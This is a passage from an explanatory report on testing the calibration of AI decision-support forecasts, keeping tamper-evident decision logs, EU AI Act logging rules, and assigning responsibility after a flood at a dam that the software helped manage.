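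Traders buy and sell after the model has made its forecast, just as a gate crew might depart from Schedule A. The Committee therefore requires two counts of breaches, one using the bank's actual profit or loss and the other using what it would have been if the bank had kept the previous evening's holdings all day. The higher count determines the zone. If only the actual result breaches the forecast, trading during the day may be the cause. If only the hypothetical result does, trading profits may have hidden a weakness in the model.

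Each trading desk has to pass its own test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, loses the right to use its model and must use the regulators' standard formula. These limits are generous, since an accurate model would produce about two or three exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5%.

The scheme's one large gap is that it covers only banks that choose to use their own models. Countries are also adopting the current version at different speeds. The European Commission expects the UK to apply the rules for internal models from 2028 and notes that the US proposed its version again in March 2026 without a start date. According to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, the Commission has adopted temporary relief for EU banks, which will run for three years from 1 January 2027 unless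 the European Parliament or the Council objects. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the relief has done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

### The price of a wide range

A bank could avoid exceptions by exaggerating its forecast losses, but a model that shows more risk also raises the bank's capital requirement. The developer of a flood system faces no such penalty. The system could give a range of 0 to 50 m on nine nights out of ten and "exactly 7 m" on the tenth. These forecasts would be useless to the operator, but the ranges would contain the outcome 90% of the time, and if the 7 m forecasts came at random, the system would usually pass both Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's.

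The interval score takes width into account. When lower scores are better, it is the width of the range plus, for a miss, a penalty proportional to the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times that distance. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the score so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that most recent work on scoring rules treats lower scores as better.

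With a peak of 5.2 m, Schedule A's range of 4.1 to 4.9 m scores 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.8. Suppose a rival forecaster had given a range of 3.8 to 5.6 m for the same schedule. That range contains 5.2 m, so its score is its width, 1.8, which is much better for that night.

Over a longer period, the narrow forecast can still score better. Suppose the rival's range always contains the outcome, while the narrow one misses by 0.3 m on one night in ten. The narrow forecaster's average score is (9 × 0.8 + 6.8)/10 = 1.4, which is better than the rival's 1.8. With two such misses in ten nights, the average rises to 2.0, which is worse than the rival's.

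Because of the factor of 20, forecasters can expect the best score when they report the range they believe. If the forecaster raises the top of the range by 1 cm, the score gets worse by 1 cm every night, but it improves by 20 cm on nights when the river goes higher still. The change improves the average score only if such nights make up more than one in 20. The forecaster therefore does best by setting the top at the level they believe the river has a 5% chance of exceeding, and the same reasoning applies to the bottom. For other coverage levels the factor is 2 divided by the promised miss rate, so it is 40 for a 95% range.

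Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 forecasts of an artificial series whose uncertainty varied from one step to the next. They compared three ways of making 95% ranges. The scores below have their sign reversed, so lower is better.

| How the ranges were made | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true uncertainty at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
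| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| With the smallest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

A coverage test can't distinguish the three. The method with the narrowest ranges also wasn't the best, because it narrowed them by shrinking the range to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. An operator would have received the most precise forecasts when precision was least justified.

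A coverage test records only whether each outcome fell within its range. An average score uses every forecast, and so does comparing an ensemble's spread with its actual errors. Gneiting and Raftery made this comparison for 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each from five simulations. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, and the typical spread among the simulations was 2.13. They consider this shortfall normal for ensembles and recommend a statistical correction.

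Comparing scores from different sets of cases can mislead, because some cases are harder to forecast than others. A system that ran during a dry winter will score better than a competitor's that faced three floods, so a fair comparison needs both systems to have forecast the same storms.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Only the approved schedule's range can be compared with what the river does, so an operator who always prefers the early, moderate release can accumulate 50 tests of ranges like A's and none of ranges like B's. The system's ranges might be accurate for schedules like A but badly wrong for schedules like B. A bank can calculate what yesterday's holdings would have earned, because it knows today's prices and can usually assume that its own choice didn't change them. A dam engineer can run a model of Schedule B with the rain that actually fell, which removes the error in the rainfall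 forecast. But if the model misrepresents the river channel, the calculated peak will also be wrong, and the check may miss the fault.

Overrides can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals have ranges that would miss. An experienced operator overrides 20 proposals, 12 of which would have missed. Of the 80 that go ahead, eight miss, so the recorded coverage is 90%, although the system's real coverage is 80%. If the deploying organisation concludes that the software needs less careful review and operators stop overriding proposals, the miss rate will double. Overriding mostly good proposals would have the opposite effect. Records of overrides help show how selective the tally is, but they can't supply the missing outcomes. Similarly, a bank that rejects a loan application on the software's advice never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

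Overriding a suggested diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has, so a hospital can check the suggestions doctors rejected too. But it may learn the correct diagnosis only for some patients. If doctors take a tissue sample only when the software lists melanoma, they may not discover the melanomas it left out until much later, if at all.

Harm can also go uncounted, as often happens with civilians hurt in military strikes. A system that predicts how many homes will flood may look accurate if the only count comes from insurance claims, which omit uninsured households. Where outcomes are missing, evaluators should report the lowest and highest possible coverage. If 40 of 50 ranges held, four missed, and the gauge failed on the other six nights, coverage was between 80% and 92%. The Basel rule would treat all six as misses, which gives the organisation a good reason to repair the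 gauge.

Conditions also change while the record grows. A bank collects 250 results in a year, but a dam with five major storms a winter needs ten years to collect 50. By then the developer may have replaced the model, the Corps may have revised the manual, and builders may have paved over part of the basin. Restarting the count after every change is the strict approach, but the record might then never be long enough for the system to fail a test. Testing the forecasts for ordinary days as well gives far more data, but most of those days are easy to forecast, so good results on them are weak evidence that the stated ranges will be reliable in a storm.

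### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if the software's forecasts are right on average, the forecast for the schedule it recommends can be too optimistic. Suppose three schedules would each lead to a river peak of 4.5 m, and the forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.24 m. The software recommends the schedule with the lowest forecast, which is usually one whose peak it underestimated. On average, the lowest of three such forecasts is 0.85 standard deviations too low, so the river will peak about 0.2 m higher than forecast.

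Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect this kind of disappointment. Even when the estimates are unbiased, choosing the highest one introduces a bias. The bias is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because estimation error then has less influence on which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's original figures, most of which were too low because of an error in their simulation. Some of the corrected results for three options follow, with the gaps and the disappointment in standard deviations of the estimates.

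| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse affects ranges as well as central forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve, the river has a 5% chance of running above each schedule's 90% range. That chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, for the recommended one of three equal schedules, and to 40% for the recommended one of ten. An operator who tallies only the approved forecasts will therefore be right to report that peaks exceed the range more than 5% of the time, even though a developer who tests all the forecasts will be right to report nothing wrong.

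These figures are the worst case, because they assume independent errors. Forecasts for one night's schedules all use the same rainfall estimate, so if that estimate is 20% too low, all the forecasts will be too low. This error is serious, but it doesn't affect which schedule looks best. The curse comes only from errors that differ between options, such as the effect of a late release on the river's timing. An operator who prefers narrow ranges runs a related risk, since some ranges are narrow only because the software has underestimated the uncertainty.

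Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate using Bayesian methods, which combine it with what was known beforehand. In the simplest version, the developer moves every forecast towards the average for all the options. If the schedules' true peaks vary about as much as the forecast errors do, each forecast should move halfway. With an average of 4.5 m, a forecast of 4.1 m would then become 4.3 m. This often leaves the ranking unchanged but gives the operator a more realistic idea of what to expect.

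Another remedy is to base the ranges on past errors from recommended schedules alone, since those errors already include the disappointment. This requires a separate record and works only while the software chooses from a similar number of similar options. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for randomised experiments, partly through simulations based on data from an online testing platform, and found that none was always best. Using the winner's estimate uncorrected worked best when the options differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another.

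## Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

On the night of the storm, the dam's software showed the operator a 90% range of 4.1 to 4.9 m for Schedule A, and the river peaked at 5.2 m. Three weeks later, an investigator enters that night's data into the software and gets a range of 4.3 to 5.3 m, which includes the peak, because the developer has since updated the flood model. If nobody saved the original range, the investigator will judge the operator by a forecast the operator never saw and won't count the original forecast as a miss.

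A decision record prevents this. It stores the system's inputs and proposals, the operator's choice, the actions and the outcome for one decision.

### A record for the reservoir

This is how the record might look for the night when the crew kept to Schedule A and the river still left its range.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Rain forecast of 85 mm, issued at 15:00; lake level read at 16:50 | Was the information current? |
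| Software and settings | Flood model 4.2, river map of 2019, risk setting 7, random seed | Could someone repeat the calculation? |
| Options and ranges | A: 4.1 to 4.9 m; B: 3.8 to 5.6 m; 38 others removed for leaving the lake too low | What else could the operator have chosen? |
| Screen | Saved image: A above B, no mention of the other 38 | What could the operator have known? |
| Review | Proposal opened at 17:02, rain gauge page at 17:05, approval at 17:11 | Was there time to check? |
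| Choice and reason | A, unchanged: "B has more chance of a peak above 5 m" | Why A? |
| Limits | 400 cubic metres a second, plus or minus 20, with the other terms of the approval | What did the operator permit? |
| Amendments | None | Did anyone change the limits? |
| Actions | Gate commands, and the flow each minute: 385 to 415 | Did the crew keep to the approval? |
| Outcome | Peak of 5.2 m at 05:10, added the next day | Did the range hold? |

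An investigator could find some of this information elsewhere, since the weather service may keep its old forecasts and the river gauge has its own log. But nobody can recover what was on the screen or how long the operator had it open unless the software saves both at the time. Here the saved screen helps the operator, because it shows that the software never disclosed the 38 schedules it had removed. The screen was open for nine minutes, which is long enough to compare two schedules, but the log can't show whether the operator spent that time reading.

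An analyst needs schedule B's range, even though nobody carried B out, to estimate how often the software recommends a schedule only because its forecast for that schedule is too optimistic.

### A published format

Organisations rarely keep all this in one place. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, points out that the software running a model logs its predictions, a separate rule engine logs the rules it applied, and monitoring tools log whether the computers were working. Laws and standards list what to record but give no common format. Solozobov, an independent researcher, proposes one, the Decision Event Schema, with six groups of fields. The right-hand column applies them to the dam.

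| Group | What it holds | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, their sources and versions, and the system's configuration | Rain forecast, lake level, risk setting |
| Decision logic | The model or rules, the output and any alternatives | Flood model 4.2, Schedules A and B |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that supplied or received results, and what happens if one fails | The weather service's forecast, the gate controller |
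| Decision quality indicators | Confidence, date of last calibration, missing or old data | The 90% claim and when someone last tested it |
| Human override record | Who overrode the system, when and why, and both versions of the output | The operator starts A an hour early |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, retention period and protection against tampering | Approval at 17:11, entry 3,204 |

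The groups correspond to ways records get worse over time. For example, the override group exists because frequent overrides can become so normal that nobody reviews them. The outcome arrives after the software has sealed the record, so the organisation adds it as a new, linked record instead of editing the old one.

The schema has a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the dam would also need fields for a range in metres and for what the screen displayed. Both are easy to add because Solozobov designed the schema to accept extra fields.

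The schema's handling of agreement is a bigger problem. For an override, the schema requires an identifier for the person and a reason. If an organisation logs the software's recommendation as the decision and the operator's approval as "no override", it doesn't have to record either. The records would then contain the least information about operators who may have pressed "approve" without reading. The schema also allows the organisation to log each approval as a human decision linked to the software's proposal. This is better because the identifier and reason are then required whether or not the operator agreed.

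### Revealing later changes

In the other version of the night, the flow ran at 455 for 90 minutes. If the log were an ordinary file, someone could change the tolerance from 20 to 60 the next morning and the breach would disappear without anyone noticing.

A hash function can expose the change. It turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

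hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the software hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator approves 400, plus or minus 20 | Entry 1 | 3f9a |
| 2. Crew opens the gates | 3f9a and entry 2 | b204 |
| 3. Flow reaches 455 | b204 and entry 3 | 71ce |
| 4. Flow returns to 400 | 71ce and entry 4 | e85d |

If someone changes the 20 to 60, entry 1 no longer hashes to 3f9a. If they replace 3f9a with the new hash, entry 2 no longer hashes to b204, and so on down the chain. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials of an open-source library that works this way, and the library detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

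However, someone who controls the storage can forge entries and recalculate the whole chain. At the speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a log of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds, and the forged version would pass every check. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the rest of a plain chain remains valid.

Someone outside the organisation therefore has to hold a piece of evidence that the forger can't reach. Sending them the entire log would be slow and might reveal secrets. A Merkle tree summarises many entries in a single hash:

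1. Hash each of the four entries separately.
2. Join the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hash the result. Do the same for entries 3 and 4.
3. Join these two new hashes and hash them. The result is the root.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the organisation gives an auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the known root. The auditor never sees the other three entries, which is useful if they contain private information. Each proof in a tree of 100,000 entries needs only 17 hashes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of that size in 97 milliseconds, and checking one entry's place in it took about 4 microseconds.

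Anchoring means sending the root to someone the organisation doesn't control, such as the town downstream or a timestamping service. If the dam's operator sends a root every hour, changing the 18:00 entries the next morning will produce a root that differs from the town's copy. Entries made since the last root was sent aren't protected in this way. The operator could also keep two versions of the log and send the root of one to the town and the root of the other to the regulator. Beshane calls this a fork, and the town and the regulator can discover it only by comparing the roots they received.

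A digital signature adds evidence of who sealed the root. The organisation signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The auditor has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, since a forger could otherwise replace the log, the signature and the key together.

### False and missing entries

| Problem | Would a hash chain alone reveal it? | Would an outside copy of the root reveal it? |
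|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old entry | Yes | Yes |
| Someone rebuilds the whole log | No | Yes, for entries already anchored |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | No | Yes, for entries already anchored |
| An entry was false from the start | No | No |
| Someone never recorded an event | No | No |

If a crew member falsely logs that someone warned the campsite, the software will seal the entry as securely as a true one. The campsite's telephone records would be better evidence of the warning than any hash. Beshane's software likewise accepts whatever time, user and model name another program supplies. It can show that the organisation recorded "model 4.2" and that nobody altered the entry afterwards, but not that model 4.2 produced the forecast.

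If the log's sequence numbers jump from 3,204 to 3,206, someone has removed an entry, but an event that never got a number leaves no gap. Signed receipts give people outside the system some protection. Beshane's software returns one for each record, so an operator who keeps the receipt for a 17:11 approval can later challenge the organisation to produce the matching entry. The town could ask for receipts of the warnings sent to it, but a person who was sent nothing, like the camper whom nobody warned, has no receipt.

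### What a safe record costs

If the software confirms an approval before the record is on disk and a storm cuts the power a moment later, the gates can be left open with no record of who opened them. Waiting until the record is on disk prevents this but takes time. Beshane measured the difference on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four processes submitting requests at once.

| What the software does before it replies | Typical wait | Requests a second |
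|---|---|---|
| Checks the request against a policy, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Also writes a signed record, which may not have reached the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waits for the disk to confirm | 16 ms | About 240 |

With eight processes, the wait for the disk doubled to 32 ms and the number of requests per second stayed about the same, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A dam operator wouldn't notice a 16 ms wait, but a payment company handling thousands of transactions per second on one machine would.

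Beshane's software is a research prototype that Beshane built alone and tested on one computer, with a simple text-matching rule in place of an AI model. The project's history is a reason for caution, because an earlier paper reported performance that the released software did not reproduce, and Beshane removed the central cryptographic component and started again. Nakrani's figures also come from the author's own tests. A chained entry took 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for an unprotected one, but neither figure includes waiting for a disk to confirm the write. Solozobov's estimates of how fast the full schema could run come from other people's published results, not from measurements of the schema.

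Beshane's software also stops accepting requests if it fails to write a record, because continuing would leave a gap in the log. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but at a dam a full disk could block a flood release, so the operator needs permission to act anyway and record the decision on paper.

### Why a complete record may not explain the decision

An investigator may want to rerun the software to see whether it gives the same answer. If the flood model uses random numbers, the investigator will need the seed, the number from which the computer generates them, so it has to be saved. Language models are harder to rerun. They usually pick each word partly at random, and even with this turned off, small differences in how the computers divide up the arithmetic can change one word and then everything after it. The company that runs the model may also have withdrawn the version that was used.

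A rerun that gives 4.2 to 5.0 m is therefore not evidence that somebody altered the log, and the record has to contain the original output as well as the means of producing it. But reruns can still show how stable a recommendation was. If the same version recommends Schedule A in only 55 of 100 attempts, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, and the operator could not have seen that.

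Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes replaying a decision from judging whether it was appropriate. An exact rerun shows only that the software gives the same result twice. In the paper's example, a bank reviews payments with a fraud score of 0.75 or more. Its model gives one payment a score of 0.72, so the payment goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. A rerun would give 0.72 again. To learn whether the score was too low or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, an investigator needs to know why someone chose 0.75.

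The same paper compares how much of the six-group record different kinds of system can supply. Software that follows written rules fills five of the groups by its nature. Systems that combine rules with machine learning fill them partly, and machine learning on its own fills few. AI agents fill none completely, because they pass parts of a task to other agents or outside services, which scatters the evidence among several organisations. The comparison rests on the schema author's reasoning about types of system, not on a survey of real ones, but the difficulty with agents is easy to see if one company's agent chooses the release schedule and another's produces the rain forecast. In guidance on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping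 such records coherent.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log this text, including rejected plans and the influence of any documents the agent retrieved. Faramesh, one of the systems that Solozobov reviews, omits it by design and records only what the agent asked to do and whether it had permission. The text may be an investigator's only clue to why an agent opened a gate, but it could also mislead, because the model generated it in the same way as the rest of its output and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that produced the answer.

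An investigator can sometimes test such an explanation. Suppose the stated reason for choosing A is a high reading from the upstream gauge. The investigator removes the reading and runs the model 100 times. If the model recommends A as often as before, the reading probably wasn't decisive.

People's explanations are open to a similar doubt. An operator who writes down a reason the next morning already knows about the 5.2 m peak, and may sincerely misremember having worried about it beforehand. Requiring the reason before the approval takes effect, and sealing it at once, prevents hindsight from influencing it. But busy operators may still type "agree" every time, and Solozobov concedes that people may come to fill in the schema's compulsory fields as a ritual. A reason is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. Reviewers can check a reason such as "B has more chance of a peak above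 5 m" against the two forecasts, unlike "A seems best".

### Private, secret and unread records

A hospital's decision records contain patients' details, and any organisation's records show how its staff work. Storing hashes in place of the details gives only limited protection because, as Beshane warns, a hash doesn't hide information with few possible values. For example, there are only about 36,500 dates of birth in a century, so anyone with a laptop can hash all of them and see which one matches. Adding a long random secret to each date before hashing it prevents this.

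Sealed records can also conflict with the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since deleting an entry breaks the chain. One solution Solozobov describes is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the person is entitled to erasure. The chain stays intact, but nobody can read the data any more. An auditor can then confirm that nobody altered the record of a patient's treatment, but cannot learn what information the software had about the patient.

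Logs may contain information that their owners will not publish, such as model settings that a developer treats as a trade secret or options that a military staff rejected. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's guidance on agents, which describes logs as a target for attackers because they gather sensitive material in one place. Anchoring still works for secret records because a root reveals nothing about the entries beneath it. An outsider who holds the root can prove that someone changed the log, but needs an investigator with access to find out what it contains.

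The storage needed for full records varies widely between fields. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. At 20 kilobytes each, records of 1,000 proposals a year for a dam would take up 20 megabytes, so there is no reason to shorten them. A company that scores 10,000 payments a second would produce about 17 terabytes a day at the same record size. For such cases the schema has two shorter versions, and Solozobov suggests keeping fuller records when the risk is high or the model's confidence is low.

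Keeping full records only for decisions the model classifies as non-routine saves space. But a model that is confidently wrong will classify its worst decisions as routine, so the organisation will have the least information about them. Also keeping full records for a random 1% of routine decisions would give investigators some chance of discovering the pattern.

Storing a record is also easier than reading it. If the dam's software tests 40 schedules against 61 versions of the storm, each proposal involves 2,440 simulated floods. Nakrani's library links each entry to the earlier ones it relied on, so a reviewer can work back from the approval to the forecast and the gauge readings, with one line for each step, instead of reading everything in chronological order. Someone must still be responsible for reviewing the logs, and Solozobov cites a warning that organisations may install comprehensive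 logging and never set up a procedure for doing so.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the developer and deploying organisation monitor it in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

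The Article doesn't specify what the logs must contain for any other kind of system. It doesn't mention rejected options, what the screen displayed or the operator's reasons. Solozobov presents protection against tampering as one of the Article's requirements, but the Article doesn't mention that either.

Articles 19 and 26(6), which Solozobov also covers, require developers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The same minimum applies to deploying organisations. Six months is short for many of the purposes a decision record serves. Testing a dam's ranges can take ten years of storms, and a melanoma that the software left off its list may go undiscovered for more than six months.

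Two technical standards, the European EN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC 24970, are meant to supply more detail. At the start of October 2026, EN 18229-1 was still a draft, and the publication of ISO/IEC 24970 remained unconfirmed.

The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and that stage was due to end on 27 July, according to the Serbian body's page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under development in September. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The standard could appear sooner, because the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that key AI standards may skip the final vote if the comment stage ends in approval (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

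The international standard is further along. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had just reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* also lists it at that stage. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the European version it names is still a draft, so the title doesn't establish that the international standard has been published.

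*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. That draft calls for logs of routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with details of each error and how the system recovered, but it doesn't impose a fixed format. The European draft counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a gauge reading that never arrived could belong in the log.

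The European draft also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to use automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the developer verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An organisation could meet that definition at the dam without being able to show why the operator chose Schedule A. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft goes beyond the six-month minimum and requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could mean years for the missed melanoma.

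## Tracing a bad outcome to the operator, the developer, the organisation or chance

Suppose the 5.2 m peak flooded a dozen cellars in the town. People who ask who is responsible might want to know who caused the flood, who deserves blame, who has to explain what happened, or who has to pay. The answers can differ. The crew member who opened the gates helped cause the flood but deserves no blame for doing what the operator had approved. The operator has to explain the choice of Schedule A even if it was a good one. An insurer that had nothing to do with the dam may pay for the damage.

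*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, draws a similar distinction with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she dropped it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means others could justifiably punish her. She also has role responsibilities, the duties of her position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Neglecting such a duty can make someone morally responsible for an accident. Most blame at a dam would be for neglected duties, since nobody there wants a flood.

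Intuition is an unreliable guide to dividing blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, people rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. A dam operator who approves a schedule devised by software falls between these cases. In another of the paper's experiments, people saw the user as less of a cause when the developer was mentioned, so an inquiry that names only the operator and the software may judge the operator too harshly.

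### Five questions in order

An investigator can reduce this risk by asking the same questions in the same order after every bad outcome and examining the operator's judgement last.

| Question | Evidence | Whom a fault points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the actions match the approval? | Gate log and an independent flow gauge | The crew, whoever maintains the gates, or whoever wrote an unclear approval |
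| 2. Did the preconditions hold all night? | Later forecasts and amendments | Whoever had to watch for a lapse, or the organisation if nobody had that job |
| 3. Do past misses fit the stated rate? | Tally of earlier decisions | The developer who claimed the rate and the organisation that went on relying on it |
| 4. Did the software compute and display the range correctly? | Saved inputs, software version and screen | The developer, or whoever supplied bad data or settings |
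| 5. Could the operator have known better and acted on it? | Other information at hand, time, authority and alternatives | The operator if both were possible, otherwise the organisation or developer that made them impossible |

The investigator checks the crew's actions first because they determine whether the range applied. If the crew departed from the approval, the investigator should still go through the other questions, because the range may also have been wrong. Investigators who stop at the first fault will tend to blame the people nearest the gates, because their actions are the easiest to check.

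A system's long-run record can be good even when its calculation on a particular night was wrong. Outcomes may fall within its stated ranges 90% of the time over many nights, although the software treated a broken rain gauge as a reading of zero on the night under investigation. The investigator assesses the operator last because judging what the operator should have noticed requires first establishing what was on the screen.

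If all five questions turn up no fault, the best explanation is chance. But somebody chose to work with 90% ranges, which means accepting a miss on about one night in ten. If the organisation made no plans for those nights, such as a telephone warning to people with cellars, it is responsible for the lack of a warning even though the miss itself was chance.

### One flood under two sets of facts

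In both of the following versions, the flow stays between 385 and 415 all night and the river peaks at 5.2 m.

| Question | Unlucky night | Outdated map |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Within the limits | Within the limits |
| Preconditions | Forecast rain stays below 100 mm and the road is closed | The same |
| Earlier misses | 6 in 50, half of them above the range | 14 in 50, 12 of them above the range |
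| Calculation and display | A rerun gives the same range, and the river map is accurate | Silt has raised the river bed since the map of 2019; the developer offered a new map in spring, and the organisation put off installing it |
| Operator | The upstream gauge agreed with the forecast | The upstream gauge read far above the forecast; the operator opened that page at 17:05 and approved A at 17:11 |

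In the case of the unlucky night, the number of earlier misses is close to the five that a sound system would average. The software had also simulated peaks above 5 m in two of its 61 runs. Nobody deserves blame, and the operator can use the record to explain the decision. The finding is provisional, because five misses in the next ten storms would be a reason to reopen it.

With the outdated map, most of the blame falls on the organisation. It had the tally and the offer of a new map, and 14 misses would put the system in the red zone under the banking formula. The developer deserves credit for offering the map, but its software kept displaying "90%" next to ranges that the developer had reason to doubt. The operator had a warning from the gauge and six minutes to call the river forecaster. Not calling was a real lapse, though a smaller one if nobody had told the operator about the 14 misses.

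It is harder to show that the map caused the damage. Sound ranges would miss 10% of the time, and these missed 28%. If the old map added misses and prevented none, it caused about 18 of every 28, so there is roughly a 64% chance that it caused this one. Even then, the wrong range contributed to the damage only if a correct one would have led to a different decision and a lower peak. If a rerun with the new map gives 4.5 to 5.4 m for Schedule A and 4.2 to 6.1 m for B, the operator would probably have chosen A anyway, and the cellars would have flooded. If the rerun also gives 3.9 to 4.7 m for Schedule C, which the software had removed to protect the summer's water supply, the operator might have preferred C. In that case, the decision to keep C off the screen contributed to the damage as well.

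### Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

The inquiry into the unlucky night found nobody to blame. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that such findings will become common as machines learn for themselves.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary device, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the device will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
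3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody then has enough control to be responsible for the machine's mistakes, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias notes that society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance, but this doesn't determine who is to blame.

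A 90% range warns the operator how far the forecast could be wrong, but it doesn't tell them which night will be the exception. A developer might argue that the warning restores the operator's control, but Matthias rejects this kind of argument in a footnote. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will, so in Matthias's view the statistic does not settle who is responsible when one fails.

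The argument is about machines that act by themselves, whereas a decision-support system leaves the choice to a person. Matthias doubts that supervision helps when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Some of this doubt applies to decision support too, because a dam operator can't check 2,440 simulated floods before approving a schedule. However, many forecasting models stay fixed between updates. A fixed model is much more like the candle than the rover, because a developer can test it on past storms and state how it performs.

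### The reply that negligence and duty are enough

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the premise that responsibility requires control at the moment when things go wrong. For example, a driver with epilepsy might have a seizure and injure a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew the risk, was able to weigh it, and chose to drive. According to the chapter, knowledge, a free decision and a causal link to the harm are enough for moral responsibility. The same applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car. They can't predict a particular accident, but they know what kinds of accident can happen, and if they don't, they have neglected a duty to find out.

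This reply works better for a system that states its uncertainty than for one that doesn't. The operator who approved Schedule A had been told that about one range in ten would miss, and so could foresee a miss but not when it would happen. That doesn't make the operator guilty, because the chapter defines a morally responsible person as the right candidate for praise or punishment, and neither has to follow. An operator who took a sensible risk still has to answer for it, and can do so by showing that the risk was sensible.

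The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* observes that a lack of control normally excuses people who were not negligent. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, adds that in some AI cases nobody holds the relevant role. That could happen at the dam if one agency bought the software, another used it, and neither had the job of counting misses. Philosophers also disagree about the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts.

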